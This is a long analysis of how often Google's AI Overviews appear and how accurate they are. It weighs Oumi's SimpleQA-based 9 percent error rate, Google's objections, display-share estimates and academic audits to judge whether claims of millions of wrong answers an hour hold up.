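Google's Search Console, which shows website owners how their sites do in search, now reports clicks from AI Overviews, and an "AI impression share" is on the way, according to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). A figure for one site at a time would not give the share of all searches that show an AI Overview.

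### What outsiders have measured

Most outside figures come from companies that sell search data to marketers. They enter a long list of queries into Google and count how many produce an overview, so the result depends heavily on the list. In November 2025, Semrush found overviews on 15.69 percent of more than 10 million keywords. The same month, Ahrefs' *What Triggers AI Overviews?* (2025) analyzed 146 million results pages. Overviews appeared on 20.5 percent of them, according to Brandon Himpfen's *Google AI Overviews Appear on 21% of Desktop Search Queries*. Advanced Web Ranking reported 60.32 percent for a set of 8,000 American keywords, according to Xponent21's *Google AI Overviews Clear 60%* (2025). At a 9 percent error rate, these shares would give 8, 11 and 31 million wrong answers an hour.

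The figures for 2026 are mostly higher. BrightEdge found overviews on about 48 percent of the queries it tracked for clients in February, up from about 31 percent a year earlier, according to SearchLab's *AI Overviews (SGE) statistics 2026* (2026). That average depends on the mix of clients, because they track searches that matter to their business and some industries have far more overviews than others. In education the share rose from 18 to 83 percent over that year, and for restaurants from 10 to 78 percent, according to WrittenlyHub's *AI Overviews Now Cover Nearly Half of Google Searches*.

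The most often quoted figures for Google as a whole are from July. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported that AI Overviews appeared on about 43 percent of all queries according to Similarweb, a web traffic company, and about 48 percent according to Semrush. Similarweb's figure had been about 15 percent a year earlier.

Similarweb and Semrush nearly agree on the share of searches that show an AI Overview, but their agreement is less reassuring because they have disagreed about the trend. In April 2025 Similarweb put the share at about 20 percent and Semrush put it at about 13 percent, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search With More AI Overviews* (2025). By that summer, Similarweb's figure had fallen to about 15 percent and Semrush's had risen to nearly 25 percent. Either the two were measuring different things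 or one of them has since changed its method.

The highest share comes from Peec AI, which tracks how brands appear in AI search. It found overviews on 86.7 percent of 500,000 prompts in April 2026 and describes this as "roughly 87% of Google searches". The prompts were mostly about products and services that businesses might buy, and Peec left out searches for a company or website by name, so the figure isn't an estimate for all searches.

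At about the same time, Xu and colleagues found a much lower share. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they entered 55,393 queries from Google's lists of trending searches, and 13.7 percent produced an overview. Many queries repeated from day to day, and with the repeats removed the share was 16.0 percent. Just over half of the queries were about sports, where overviews are uncommon. Without the sports queries, the share would have been 17.8 percent.

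Overviews appeared on 64.7 percent of the queries that began with a question word or a verb such as "is" or "can", but on only 9.5 percent of the others. The rate was 84 percent for questions beginning with "how" and 48 percent for those beginning with "who". SimpleQA consists of questions, so Oumi tested Google on the kind of query most likely to show an overview. Most searches are not phrased as questions, and only 8 percent of the trending queries were.

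Even so, phrasing can't explain the whole gap between this study and Similarweb. At the rates Xu and colleagues found, 61 percent of all searches would have to be questions for the overall share to reach 43 percent. Query length doesn't explain everything either. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 3.4 percent of two-word queries, while Peec found them on 64.6 percent, according to eMarketer's *Post-purchase searches top Google AI Overview rates across the funnel*. Subject matter is the most likely reason, since a two-word trending search is often a name in the news, while one in Peec's data is more likely to be a type of product.

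### Queries, searches and countries

The share of distinct queries that show an AI Overview can be very different from the share of actual searches that show one. Suppose people search for "facebook" 910 times and enter nine long questions ten times each, and Google shows an overview only for the questions. Overviews then appear for 90 percent of the distinct queries but in 9 percent of the 1,000 searches.

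According to SearchLab, nearly 60 percent of the keywords for which Semrush found an AI Overview had 100 or fewer searches a month. This suggests that many keyword lists overstate the share of searches that show an overview, though a list can also understate it by leaving out the long questions that people make up on the spot.

The best evidence on actual searches is old. It comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, which recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. Of those searches, 18 percent produced an AI summary. The share was 8 percent for searches of one or two words and 53 percent for those of ten words or more. Pew recorded the searches people actually made, so a search made many times was counted many times. A count of users is a poor measure of how often summaries appear. In the same month, 58 percent of the participants saw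 at least one AI summary, more than three times the share of searches that showed one.

Similarweb also records the browsing of a panel of people, so its 43 percent may be a share of actual searches, but the July coverage didn't explain how the company calculated it. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), a study of that panel's clicks from January to April 2026, put overviews on "20%+ of all searches". This is compatible with 43 percent, but someone who believed the share was already that high probably wouldn't have described it that way.

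AI Overviews have since become more common on searches for brand names. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reported that the share on the brand keywords it tracks was near 27 percent for most of the month, jumped to 90.5 percent on 27 September and stayed above 80. People search for brands very often, so the July figures may now be too low. But combining a higher share from late 2026 with Oumi's 9 percent would be a mistake, because Google has replaced the model since February and someone who types a company's name usually isn't asking the kind of factual question Oumi tested.

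Most of these measurements are also American, while the five trillion searches are worldwide. Xu and colleagues ran every search from northern Virginia, and Pew's participants all lived in the United States. SearchLab looked for reliable display shares by country and found none. Peec found overviews on 76 percent of its commercial prompts inside the European Union, 90.3 percent outside it and none in France. If this pattern holds for other searches, countries with few or no overviews lower the worldwide share. Each drop of ten percentage points in the display share lowers the estimate by about 5 million wrong answers an hour.

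### The estimate with a display share

The estimate requires the share of searches that showed an AI Overview in February 2026, the month of the 9 percent error rate. BrightEdge has a figure for that month, but only for its clients' queries. Two rough calculations give a lower share. If Pew's 18 percent grew in the same proportion as BrightEdge's figure did between February 2025 and February 2026, it would have reached 28 percent. If Similarweb's share rose steadily from 15 percent in July 2025 to 43 percent in July 2026, it would have been about 31 percent in February. Neither calculation is very reliable on its own, but both suggest a share of around 30 percent.

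The table applies the 9 percent error rate to 571 million searches an hour. The last column shows how many searches there are for each wrong answer, including searches without an overview.

| Display share | Where it comes from | Wrong answers an hour | Searches per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Every search shows an overview | 51 million | 11 |
| 87% | Peec AI, commercial prompts, April 2026 | 45 million | 13 |
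| 50% | Chandler's assumption, April 2026 | 26 million | 22 |
| 48% | BrightEdge, February 2026; Semrush, July 2026 | 25 million | 23 |
| 43% | Similarweb, July 2026 | 22 million | 26 |
| 30% | Rough estimate for February 2026 | 15 million | 37 |
| 18% | Pew, actual American searches, March 2025 | 9 million | 62 |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending queries, March–April 2026 | 7 million | 81 |

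Chandler's assumption of 50 percent is close to the figures from BrightEdge and Semrush. It was reasonable, though probably somewhat high for all searches at the time.

The Times's "tens of millions" an hour is accurate if 43 or 48 percent of searches show an AI Overview. At 30 percent it is somewhat exaggerated, because most people would take the phrase to mean at least 20 million. The "millions an hour" in The Decoder and in Ars Technica's headline would be a good description if the share were below about 19 percent. "Tens of millions a day" would need a share as low as 8 percent, and none of the overall figures for 2026 is that low.

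Uncertainty about the share of searches that show an AI Overview affects the estimate more than the sampling error in Oumi's test does. If the share is 30 percent, an error rate anywhere in the sampling range of 7.6 to 10.4 percent gives 13 to 18 million wrong answers an hour, while varying the share from 13.7 to 48 percent at a fixed error rate of 9 percent gives 7 to 25 million.

Searches in AI Mode make little difference to an estimate for February. They can't show an AI Overview, so if Google includes them in its total, counting them would make the estimate too high. But SparkToro found that only 0.34 percent of American searches went to AI Mode in the first four months of 2026. Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* that AI Mode had 6.8 percent of the searches in Similarweb's data in October, so the correction would be larger now.

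### How low the error rate would have to be

Because Google handles so many searches, even a much more accurate product would give a large number of wrong answers. Ten million an hour is 1.75 percent of 571 million searches, so the estimate reaches ten million whenever the display share multiplied by the error rate is at least 1.75 percent. For one million an hour, the product has to be only 0.175 percent. Dividing these thresholds by a display share gives the error rate needed to reach each total:

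| Display share | 1 million an hour | 10 million an hour | 20 million an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.18% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 48% | 0.37% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| 43% | 0.41% | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 0.58% | 5.8% | 11.7% |
| 13.7% | 1.3% | 12.8% | 25.6% |

If AI Overviews appear on 43 percent of searches, Similarweb's figure, Oumi's error rate could be more than double the true rate and there would still be ten million wrong answers an hour. The stricter reading of "tens of millions", at least 20 million, leaves much less room for error because it requires an error rate of at least 8.1 percent, which is within the margin of sampling error of Oumi's result.

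"Millions an hour" is much harder to dispute. AI Overviews would give two million wrong answers an hour at an error rate of 0.8 percent if they appeared on 43 percent of searches, or at 2.6 percent if they appeared on 13.7 percent, the share Xu and colleagues found. At the 43 percent share, they would have to be right more than 99.5 percent of the time to give fewer than one million wrong answers an hour.

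## What did Google object to, and do the objections hold?

Google made three objections to the Times–Oumi analysis: SimpleQA contains wrong answers, an AI model did the grading, and the questions differ from what people search for. The wrong answers in SimpleQA probably inflated the error rate, perhaps from about 6 percent to 9, and mistakes by the AI grader may have added another percentage point or two. Oumi's data can't show whether the choice of questions raised or lowered the rate. Google never pointed out that many searches show no AI Overview, although accounting for this would have cut the hourly estimate more than correcting either the SimpleQA answers or the grading.

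### What Google said

In a two-sentence statement to the Times in April, Ned Adriance said that the study has "serious holes" and doesn't reflect what people search for on Google. The Times also paraphrased Google's complaint that SimpleQA contains incorrect information.

In July, Google gave a longer statement to Ortiz, who writes for The Deep View. Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, and called SimpleQA "an old benchmark that is known for being full of errors".

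The July statement also said that Google's Gemini models "lead the industry in accuracy". Google's own testing gives this some support. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (December 2025) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first of 15 models on four factuality tests, with an average score of 68.8 percent. But none of the tests covered AI Overviews, and even the industry's most accurate model can get many answers wrong.

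Google told Ars Technica that it picks the right model for each query. In November 2025, it announced that it would send the most challenging questions to Gemini 3 and simpler tasks to faster models. It then edited the announcement to cover only AI Mode, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026). AI Overviews began using Gemini 3 Pro for complex questions in January 2026, but only for paying subscribers.

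Google's remark about models doesn't undermine Oumi's method, because Oumi graded what Google displayed on the ordinary results page, and the error rate therefore already includes the effect of Google's choice of model. But the 91 percent accuracy Oumi measured in February 2026 is not a score for Google's best model. Google may have given many of Oumi's questions to a faster model, even when the answers were hard to find, because a question about the year a museum opened is short and looks simple.

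### Wrong answers in SimpleQA

OpenAI estimates that about 3 percent of SimpleQA is faulty, based on a check that Wei and colleagues ran on the finished test. They had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and an AI grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers read those 56 and found that the grader had rejected 15 good answers. In another 13 cases, the trainer had given an incomplete answer or misread a source. In the remaining 28, there were real problems with the question or its reference answer.

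Ambiguity was one of the most common problems. A question about the distance between two cities, for example, might not specify driving or flying. Reputable sources also contradicted each other. History.com and Wikipedia disagreed on when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Some questions had two right answers, such as when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition, which was in both 2014 and 2015.

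Suppose that on 3 percent of the questions, Google gave a right answer and GPT-5 marked it wrong because of a faulty reference answer. The error rate would fall from 9 percent to about 6 percent. In Webb's counts, 48 of the 137 overviews marked incorrect would have been correct, leaving 89 incorrect out of 1,609. If 43 percent of searches show an AI Overview, the hourly estimate would fall from 22 million wrong answers to 15 million.

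The 3 percent of questions that are faulty could lower Google's accuracy score by at most three percentage points, and the effect may be smaller because a faulty question doesn't always count against Google. An AI Overview that dated the Rolls-Royce exhibit to 2014 would be marked correct if 2014 was the year in the answer key. If the trainers relied on a mistaken web page, Google may have relied on the same page and received credit for a wrong answer.

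But the faulty share may be higher than 3 percent. Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, checked the questions more strictly when they built SimpleQA Verified. They kept only 1,000 of the 4,326 questions, which could give the impression that Google found three-quarters of SimpleQA to be wrong. Most of the cuts had nothing to do with errors:

| Reason for removing questions | Questions removed |
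|---|---|
| Another question had the same source page | 1,231 |
| The source's publisher restricts how AI companies use its pages | 809 |
| Too many questions had the same type of answer or topic | 637 |
| Another question was very similar | 431 |
| The question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed | 145 |
| All the leading models tested got it right | 73 |
| Total | 3,326 |

The 145 ambiguous or disputed questions were 12 percent of the 1,218 that remained at that stage. That figure overstates the problem in SimpleQA as a whole, because Haas and colleagues' earlier cuts favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a faulty reference answer can make every model appear to be wrong. If the other 3,108 questions were all sound, the 145 would be 3.4 percent of SimpleQA. The faulty share by Google's stricter standard is therefore probably between 3.4 and 12 percent. "Full of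 errors" is an exaggeration, but the upper end of this range is higher than Oumi's 9 percent error rate, so faulty questions could in principle account for every answer that GPT-5 marked wrong.

Google's objections can't account for all of the wrong answers. The Times checked several errors against other evidence and found that Google really was wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes another of the newspaper's examples, a question about which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. The AI Overview cited a suitable tourism page but answered the Neuse River. The correct answer was the Little River.

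Google's stricter standard also removes some questions that have a clear answer. Wikipedia gives two opening years for the Bob Marley Museum, so a question about when it opened could fail a rule against conflicting sources, even though a newspaper report from the time settles the year. People often find conflicting sources when they look something up, and a search summary that relies on the wrong one still misinforms them.

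The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier Google model, give a rough idea of how often a model is marked wrong on a faulty question. It scored 54.0 percent on the 1,218 questions and 56.5 percent after Haas and colleagues removed 145 of them. The model answered nearly every question, so these scores are close to the share it got right, which works out to about 658 correct answers before the removal and 606 after. So it had matched the answer key on roughly 52 of the 145 removed questions, more than a third. AI Overviews may match it more often, since they can find the web pages that OpenAI's trainers used.

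### Oumi's reply about the answer key

Webb, replying for Oumi, said that Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, but that Gemini models' scores on it are within about 3 percent of their scores on the test Oumi used. If faulty questions had badly distorted the results, the gap would probably be larger. Webb also left readers to decide whether it was valid to criticize Oumi for not testing Google's product on Google's own dataset.

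The similar scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because Haas and colleagues made the test harder after correcting it, which hid most of the corrections' effect. Removing ambiguous and disputed questions, and accepting nearly right numbers, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4 percent. The researchers then removed 73 of the easiest remaining questions, to leave future models room to improve, and the score fell to 55.6 percent, close to the model's 55.1 percent on the original SimpleQA.

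A gap of 3 points is also a larger share of the errors for AI Overviews than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering from memory, got about 45 percent of the questions wrong, so 3 points were a small part of its errors. For a product with a 9 percent error rate, 3 points are a third of them.

SimpleQA Verified, the test Google prefers, also has a problem, because models with search score almost perfectly on it. If AI Overviews did as well as those models, faulty questions or grading mistakes would account for nearly all of the 9 percent error rate Oumi found. But Google may generate AI Overviews with a faster model, or with less searching, than its researchers used. Google could settle the question by running AI Overviews on SimpleQA Verified and publishing the score.

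### One AI grading another

Grading an answer is much easier than finding it when the grader has an answer key. To say when the Bob Marley Museum opened, Google had to find relevant pages and choose between two years, while GPT-5 only had to compare Google's answer, 1987, with the 1986 in the answer key. Haas and colleagues found that GPT-5 could answer just 51 percent of SimpleQA Verified from memory, but it didn't need to know the answers to grade them.

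Google relies on AI graders too, as Webb pointed out. Haas and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade every model's answers on SimpleQA Verified, including Gemini's. Google can't reasonably treat AI grading as a flaw in itself while using it for its own published scores.

It can still ask how often the grader was wrong. Webb's reply was that every measurement has some uncertainty, and that one can estimate a judge model's mistakes by checking a sample by hand and then adjust for them. The principle is correct. Let *a* be the share of correct overviews that GPT-5 marks wrong, and *b* the share of wrong overviews that it marks correct. If the true error rate is *e*, the measured rate *m* is:

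*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *b*)*e*

Solving for the true rate gives:

*e* = (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

To use this formula, Oumi would need *a* and *b* for GPT-5, but Webb published hand-check figures only for HallOumi. Even if Oumi had checked GPT-5 in the same way, a sample of 25 overviews, the size used for HallOumi, would be too small to estimate *a* and *b* precisely. If GPT-5 had made no mistakes on 25 correct overviews, *a* could still be as high as 11 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, which would be enough on its own to produce a measured error rate of 9 percent.

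OpenAI's check of SimpleQA provides a better estimate. Its grader rejected 15 of the third trainer's roughly 959 correct answers, or 1.6 percent. If GPT-5 rejected correct AI Overviews at the same rate and never accepted a wrong one, the true error rate would be about 7.5 percent instead of 9. GPT-5 is newer than OpenAI's grader and may make fewer mistakes, but it had to grade longer answers.

This correction adds to the one for faulty questions, because Wei and colleagues counted the two problems separately. Applying both in full lowers the error rate to roughly 4.5 percent, half of what Oumi reported. AI Overviews would then still give about 11 million wrong answers an hour if they appear in 43 percent of searches, and about 8 million if they appear in 30 percent.

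GPT-5 judged whether the answers were accurate, but several reports said HallOumi did. The Decoder wrote that Oumi verified the answers with HallOumi, and Ortiz attributed to Google the complaint that HallOumi assessed the accuracy of AI Overviews. Doubts about HallOumi therefore apply only to the ungrounded share, not to the 9 percent figure. They are more serious there because HallOumi++ had no answer key and had to decide how much a passage implies, which takes more judgment than comparing two dates.

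### Questions that few people ask

Adriance was right that SimpleQA doesn't resemble ordinary searches. One of its questions asks for the full name of the woman the British linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Another, which Google kept in SimpleQA Verified, asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season.

It is harder to say whether this makes AI Overviews look worse than they are. The Decoder argued that it does, since OpenAI chose hard questions and designed the test for models without internet access. Haas and colleagues describe most of the questions as niche. Google may find only two or three pages on a niche question, so a mistake on one of them can determine the answer. One bad page does little harm when the question is popular, because many other pages usually agree on the answer.

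SimpleQA is easier than ordinary searching in other ways. Each question must have a single, unchanging answer, which rules out recent news, such as Hulk Hogan's death, along with advice and matters of opinion. The questions also had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so the answers had been available for more than two years by Oumi's second test.

OpenAI's requirement that sources come from two websites also excludes most "data voids", Google's term for subjects on which the web has few good pages. So the test leaves out some situations where Google has said AI Overviews go wrong.

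Google objected to SimpleQA's age, but that age may also have helped AI Overviews. OpenAI published the questions and answers in 2024, so a Gemini model could have learned some of them in training, which would make the measured error rate too low. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is a common concern with public tests.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that it is an open question whether a system that does well on short factual answers does well on long ones full of facts. Oumi's test doesn't settle this, because GPT-5 graded only the requested fact in each answer.

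Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon approved of testing through the regular search page and told Ortiz that third-party evaluations are crucial, because a company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest. He called Google's point about the questions "somewhat valid", which seems about right. The objection is a good reason not to treat 9 percent as the error rate for all searches, but it doesn't show that the real rate is lower.

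Google's own researchers have also tested models on questions that few people would ask. For one of the factuality tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), they started with questions reflecting the interests of many users, then kept only those that were difficult for models. One question is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Developers select hard questions because easy ones no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. The resulting scores are useful for comparing models but are a weaker guide to how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer.

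Measuring that would require a random sample of real searches, so that common queries count for more than rare ones. Google can do this most easily because it has the search logs. It wrote in 2024 that it had evaluated AI Overviews on "samples of typical user queries" before launch, but it didn't publish the results.

### The 28 percent figure

The Times compared Oumi's results with a test in which Google found Gemini 3 wrong 28 percent of the time. The article doesn't name the test, but it was almost certainly SimpleQA Verified. Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72.1 percent of the questions on that test correctly, which leaves 27.9 percent.

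That is a different measurement from Oumi's:

| | Google's 28 percent | Oumi's 9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| System | Gemini 3 Pro by itself | AI Overviews on the results page |
| Web search | No | Yes |
| Questions | SimpleQA Verified | SimpleQA |
| Date | Published December 2025 | Tested February 2026 |

Comparing the two rates suggests that search prevents about two-thirds of the errors the model would otherwise make. This figure is rough because the questions differ and the models probably did too. *Just ask anything*, Google's January 2026 announcement of the new default model, didn't specify the Pro version, and The Decoder thought Google was probably using Flash, a less capable version. If so, search may have prevented an even larger share of the errors.

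Even for Gemini 3 Pro, 28 percent may slightly overstate the rate of false answers, because questions that a model doesn't really answer also count against its accuracy. The effect was probably small, since the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, left only 1.1 percent of questions unanswered.

The Times called Google's results "similar" to Oumi's, and some outlets blurred the difference further. Chandler wrote that Gemini 3, "which currently powers AI Overview", gives incorrect information in 28 percent of queries. The word "queries" makes this sound like a figure for Google Search. Futurism called Google's tests "no less damning" than Oumi's. Both articles, like the Times, added that AI Overviews do better because they use search results. But a reader who missed that qualification could think Google had admitted to an error rate three times as high as Oumi's. Applied to all Google searches,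 28 percent would mean 160 million wrong answers an hour.

The comparison supports Google's claim that AI Overviews are more accurate than Gemini alone. It doesn't help Google dispute the 9 percent figure, because Oumi measured that with search already in use.

### What Google left out

Google did not dispute the figure of five trillion searches in any of these statements, or point out that many searches show no AI Overview. Its complaint about unrepresentative questions comes closest to challenging the hourly estimate, which assumes that AI Overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. But that complaint concerns the error rate, and even a representative set of questions would not show what share of searches display an AI Overview.

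Pointing out that AI Overviews don't appear on every search would have helped Google more than complaining about wrong reference answers. If they appear on 43 percent of searches, the estimated number of wrong answers falls by 57 percent, while lowering the error rate from 9 to 6 percent reduces it by a third. But to quantify this argument, Google would have had to reveal how often AI Overviews appear, which it had declined to do in 2025, according to Mashable's *Google AI overviews: Confident when wrong, yet more visible than ever* (2025).

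Google has not responded to the 9 percent estimate with its own error rate. It compared AI Overviews with featured snippets in 2024 but gave no percentage. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google had published no comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data for AI Overviews. He argued that companies deploying AI on this scale should pay for independent audits.

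## Do tests on real searches find similar error rates?

Two academic studies from 2026 tested AI Overviews on other kinds of questions, but neither measured what Oumi did, so they can't confirm or refute its 9 percent error rate. Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, compared overviews on trending searches with the pages they cite and found no support for 11.0 percent of the claims, though many of those claims may be true. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues graded overviews on health questions. They found that 22 percent of overviews made a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that physicians had said to avoid, but this rate covers only the questions for which physicians had named such a claim.

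### How Xu and colleagues checked the claims

Over 40 days, a program entered 55,393 trending queries in 19 categories and saved the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared, along with the pages they cited.

Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, then broke each overview into claims that state one fact apiece. An overview about the 2026 NFL Draft became 13 claims, with a separate one for each of several TV channels. Grok compared every claim with the full text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels:

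| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0 percent of claims that were unsupported. Cited pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1 percent of the claims, and Grok found nothing about another 7.0 percent in the text the program had retrieved.

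Two people checked samples of Grok's work. Only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but Grok had missed about one in six of the facts in those overviews. In the NFL example, its list of channels leaves out ESPN. The checkers also reviewed 100 labels, 20 of each kind, and disagreed with two, both too generous. This check was much more thorough than the one Oumi published. Still, 20 is a small sample for the "clear" label, which covers nearly 83,000 claims. If 5 percent of the claims that Grok counted as supported had no support, the unsupported share would be above 15 percent.

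Another problem could make the unsupported share too high. The program didn't read posts and videos on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, so a claim taken from a YouTube video could look unsupported. Xu and colleagues found 5,658 unsupported claims in overviews that cited at least one such platform. If the missing material backed up all of them, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3 percent. That figure is too low, because some of those claims contradicted a page the program did read. If only the claims missing from the pages it read are counted as supported, the share is 6.7 percent.

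### Results by topic

Health had the lowest share of unsupported claims, at 5.2 percent, followed by politics at 6.4 percent and science at 8.2 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may be stricter on subjects where mistakes do more harm. But the health result comes from only 74 overviews, because few trending searches are about health.

At the other extreme, 51.8 percent of the claims in the Climate category were unsupported, mostly because of a delay in collecting the cited pages. Many of these overviews answered queries such as "weather today" with temperatures and chances of rain from Google's live weather data. The program often read the cited weather pages hours or days later, when the forecast had changed. Grok correctly marked these claims as not matching the pages, but they may have been accurate when Google displayed them.

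Searches about school closings caused the same problem in Jobs & Education. When Xu and colleagues removed 12 overviews with live information from that category, its unsupported share fell from 23.2 to 12.3 percent. After similar corrections in Technology and Shopping, the unsupported share was between 5 and 14 percent in every category except Climate.

The weather problem has little effect on the overall figure because only 128 of the overviews came from Climate. If those 128 contained the average number of claims, leaving them out would lower the unsupported share from 11.0 to about 10.3 percent.

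### Unsupported claims and wrong answers

One overview stated that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site. Grok labeled the claim "omitted" because AXS didn't appear in any of the cited pages, but the claim could still be true.

Even when sources conflict, a claim may be true. One overview dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024, as Netflix did, while another cited source, The Hollywood Reporter, gave 2023. Google may have chosen the right year. The claims labeled incorrect are more likely to be real errors. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

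The 11 percent also shouldn't be compared with Oumi's 9 percent because Xu and colleagues calculated a rate per claim, while Oumi calculated a rate per answer. The average overview in Xu and colleagues' study contained about 13 claims. If nine out of 100 overviews of that length gave the wrong answer and everything else in them was right, Oumi's error rate would be 9 percent, but only 0.7 percent of the 1,300 claims would be false. If all 100 gave the right answer but each got one minor detail wrong, Oumi's error rate would be zero, but 7.7 percent of the claims would be false.

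Grouping the claims by overview doesn't solve this. Every claim had support in 41.9 percent of the overviews, and fewer than half of the claims did in 2.7 percent. The 2,609 claims that a cited page contradicted could be spread over as many as 35 percent of the overviews, or concentrated in far fewer. Either way, we don't know how often the contradicted claim was the one the user wanted. Some trending queries, such as "bridgeport", aren't questions that could have a right answer.

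### Health questions

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, tested 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy on 8 and 9 April 2025. They took 1,037 from a public collection of Bing searches. They wrote the other 471 by wording each of 157 yes-or-no questions in a neutral, a positive and a negative way, such as asking whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. Google showed an AI Overview for 84 percent of the questions.

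Human reviewers compared the AI Overview and the featured snippet on 322 results pages where Google showed both. They found inconsistencies on about a third of the pages. The numbers didn't match on 18.7 percent, and 11.8 percent had some other mismatch, such as a different level of risk. Only 1.8 percent, about six pages, had a direct contradiction, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

This isn't an error rate either, because when an overview and a snippet disagree, the snippet may be the one that is wrong, and when they agree, both may be wrong. The reviewers found 97 percent of the overviews highly relevant to the question, but a relevant answer can still be false. Only 11 percent of the overviews suggested consulting a medical professional. Omitting that advice may be serious for some questions, though Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for when it is needed.

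In the code of the results pages, they also found 157 AI Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. Of the hidden overviews that could be compared with a snippet, 31 percent were consistent with it, against 67 percent of the visible ones. Google therefore seems to hold back some of its worse answers. If it relaxed this filter to show overviews on more searches, the error rate could rise even if the model stayed the same.

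Agnoli and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they submitted to Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Almost all produced an AI Overview, and 3,474 overviews were usable. For each HealthBench question, physicians wrote criteria that add points for what a good answer should include and subtract points for what it should avoid. One criterion adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

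OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the overviews. On a sample of answers that physicians had already graded, its grades matched the physicians' grades slightly more often than the physicians' grades matched each other.

The overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy. Of the points they lost, 89 percent were for leaving something out, so the score doesn't mean that nearly half of what they told users was false. Stated errors accounted for the loss of only about 5 percent of the available points. The overviews scored much lower on completeness, at 21.6 percent, partly because HealthBench rewards longer answers than Google usually gives.

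Two other results from the audit are closer to an error rate:

| Criterion | Overviews it applied to | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Contains no factually incorrect information | 861 | 6.6% |
| Avoids specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims named by physicians | 2,065 | 22.2% |

The 6.6 percent is close to Oumi's 9 percent, but it is probably too low, because 28 percent of the overviews that passed this general check still made a specific claim that physicians had warned against. One advised monitoring blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

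The 22.2 percent is probably too high for health questions overall, because it covers only questions with a foreseeable mistake. It amounts to about 458 overviews, or 13 percent of the 3,474. Even if the rest had no inaccurate or potentially harmful claims, that 13 percent would be higher than Oumi's error rate. But Oumi counted only wrong answers to the question asked, while the physicians' criteria cover anything in the overview, including advice that is risky but not false.

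HealthBench questions are also a poor match for ordinary searches. Their median length is 31 words, and some combine several turns of a conversation into one query. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis with only single questions of at most 44 words, and the combined score for accuracy and completeness barely changed, from 39.3 to 39.6 percent. That suggests the very long queries don't explain the result, but 44 words is still long for a search. Google's objection that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for applies to this test too.

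The audit also provides the best evidence that missing support doesn't reliably indicate errors. Agnoli and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate and complete physicians would consider it. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. This may be because Gemini writes some answers mainly from what it learned in training and finds links afterward, though the audit couldn't test this.

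### Why Oumi found three times as many unsupported claims

HallOumi++ classified about a third of the claims in Oumi's test as unsupported, while Grok classified 11 percent that way in the Washington University study. The gap is probably due in part to Grok having access to the full pages, while HallOumi++ had only the linked passages.

How much text counts as one claim may matter just as much. Oumi counted about three claims per overview, while Xu and colleagues counted about 13, which suggests that Oumi treated a whole sentence as one claim. A sentence with four facts, one of them unsupported, would then count as one unsupported claim in Oumi's test but as one unsupported claim out of four in the other. If each fact independently had an 11 percent chance of being unsupported, 37 percent of four-fact sentences would contain at least one unsupported fact (1 − 0.89⁴ = 0.37). The real effect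 is smaller because unsupported facts tend to occur together, and Oumi may have counted fewer claims because its overviews were shorter. Still, splitting sentences into separate facts could explain much of the difference between the two results.

The gap nearly disappears when whole overviews are compared. Xu and colleagues found that 42 percent of overviews were fully supported. In Oumi's February 2026 data, 39 percent were both correct and fully supported, and the total fully supported share could be as high as 48 percent if all the incorrect overviews were also fully supported.

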